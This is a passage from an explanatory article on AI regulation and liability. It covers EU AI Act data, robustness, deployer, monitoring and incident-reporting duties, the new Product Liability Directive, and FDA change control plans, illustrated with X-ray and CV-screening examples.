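A high-risk system that reaches the market before its date in the table stays outside the act unless its provider later changes its design significantly. Retraining might or might not count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

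### Data quality, robustness and attacks

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, in view of the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. The legal comparison is therefore between the data and the reference population. If the X-ray company offered its software only for patients with a cough and a fever, leaving job applicants out of its data would not breach the article, but adding extra records of sick patients might.

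The article also covers the choice of label, because it requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that used the cost of care as a measure of illness, as the algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues did, would have to state and defend that assumption.

The European Commission's *Article 15* deals separately with natural problems and attacks. It requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) links this robustness to distribution shift, including shifts that a model causes by influencing its own future inputs. Another paragraph of Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" and lists data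 poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

The reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes suggests that an attacker counts as unauthorised if nobody authorised the manipulation, even if the attacker, like the billing contractor, had permission to use the system. A provider might argue for a narrower reading that excludes such attackers, but that would leave out many of the attacks that Siva Kumar and colleagues catalogued, since most of them involve no break-in.

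A finding that an attack or a change in the world caused the incident therefore does not automatically clear the provider, because the system may not have been resilient enough. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions. For the X-ray software, sensitivity and specificity would be more useful than precision, because a precision of 69% means little unless the company also gives the prevalence.

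### When a deployer becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* states that a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The company whose staff screen CVs with Copilot could be in this position. It would then be responsible for the quality of the data, even though another company trained the model.

If a customer turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must help by supplying documentation, technical access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that customers must not make that change. The exemption is fair to a provider that never wanted the new use, but it means that deployers who ignore a prohibition are the least likely to learn how the system fails.

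For a system that is already high-risk, as the clinics' software probably is, the test is whether the deployer has made a "substantial modification". The act's definition includes a change to the system that modifies its assessed purpose. It is unclear whether using unchanged software on job applicants counts as a change to the system. If it does not, the clinics would remain deployers, with a separate duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions for use.

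### Monitoring and reporting

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the European Commission no longer has to impose a standard monitoring plan and must instead publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider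 can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes, such as retraining the only copy. Testing a saved copy avoids this problem.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists Articles 72 and 73 as in force since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only part of the act. But the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and the exemption for systems already on the market covers the whole act. If these provisions are read literally, no provider has a duty to report until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission could clarify this, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The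 AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published around the time of the July amendments, reports that the Commission had not yet issued its final guidance on serious incidents.

### Liability for defective products

The AI Act regulates what companies must do, while the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who compensates injured people. The directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers death, physical and medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. Someone denied a loan because of a biased model cannot claim under it for the discrimination alone. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

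A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the relevant cybersecurity requirements. A manufacturer can therefore be liable for harm from off-label use if it should have foreseen that use and made the product safer.

The directive gives legal weight to the release-day test. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. A company might use this defence for a model that worked well until a new virus variant appeared. But a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect comes from software updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers will therefore find it hard to blame a change in the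 world if it could have updated the model to handle that change.

Injured people often lack the records they need to prove a defect. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer does not comply. If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but may be unable to do so if it has deleted its logs.

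The directive does not cover a deployer's ordinary carelessness. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability, so a patient who blames the clinics for misusing the software would have to rely on national law.

### Planned changes to medical software

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to a medical device usually needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it again. This can delay a repair. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

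- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for making them, which covers data management, retraining, testing and updates;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company can then make the approved changes without a new submission. The plan suits problems whose repair a company can foresee, such as recalibrating scores at hospitals with different disease rates or retraining on images from a new scanner. It does not suit a new intended use. If the FDA had reviewed the X-ray company's software only for patients with symptoms, the company could not use such a plan to start offering it for screening job applicants.

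A retraining plan can also help an attacker. If it allows retraining every three months on customer data, anyone who can alter those data knows when the changes will enter the model. The plan should therefore require engineers to check where new data came from and to test each version of the model on a fixed set of cases that customers cannot change.

The FDA's policy on monitoring is less definite. In January 2025, the agency issued draft guidance recommending that companies describe in their applications how they would monitor AI devices after release. That September, it asked the public how best to measure performance in use and detect changes such as data drift. A company can include monitoring in its change plan, but a drop in performance does not show which of the planned changes, if any, is the right one.

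### Where the law needs one answer

Reporting rules generally do not require a single cause. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA's definition of "caused or contributed" includes poor design, labelling and user error, so a company can't withhold a report merely because a doctor also made a mistake.

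Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can also be liable for damage that has several causes. Suppose the billing contractor alters an X-ray by exploiting a weakness that the company should have closed, and a patient suffers €90,000 of damage. If the weakness makes the software defective and contributed to the injury, the company is liable for the full €90,000, even though someone else committed the fraud. It can try to recover money from the contractor under national law. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, either can be made to pay all of it. But a court can reduce the award if the patient was also at fault. In the Tesla case, the Florida jury instead assigned percentages of fault, and Tesla was liable for only its 33% of the compensation.

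Under the directive, evidence of another cause therefore helps a manufacturer only if it shows that the same injury would have happened without the defect. The X-ray company can escape liability by proving that the patient would have been injured in the same way even if the software had been safe, but not by proving only that the contractor contributed to the injury.

Under Article 25, either the original provider of a high-risk system keeps the provider's duties or the company that changed the system takes them on. An authority cannot divide the duties by percentage. Scope creep makes it hard to tell which company has them. A firm might use an assistant to polish job advertisements, then to summarise applications, and eventually to rank the applicants. An authority would have to decide at which step the purpose became high-risk.
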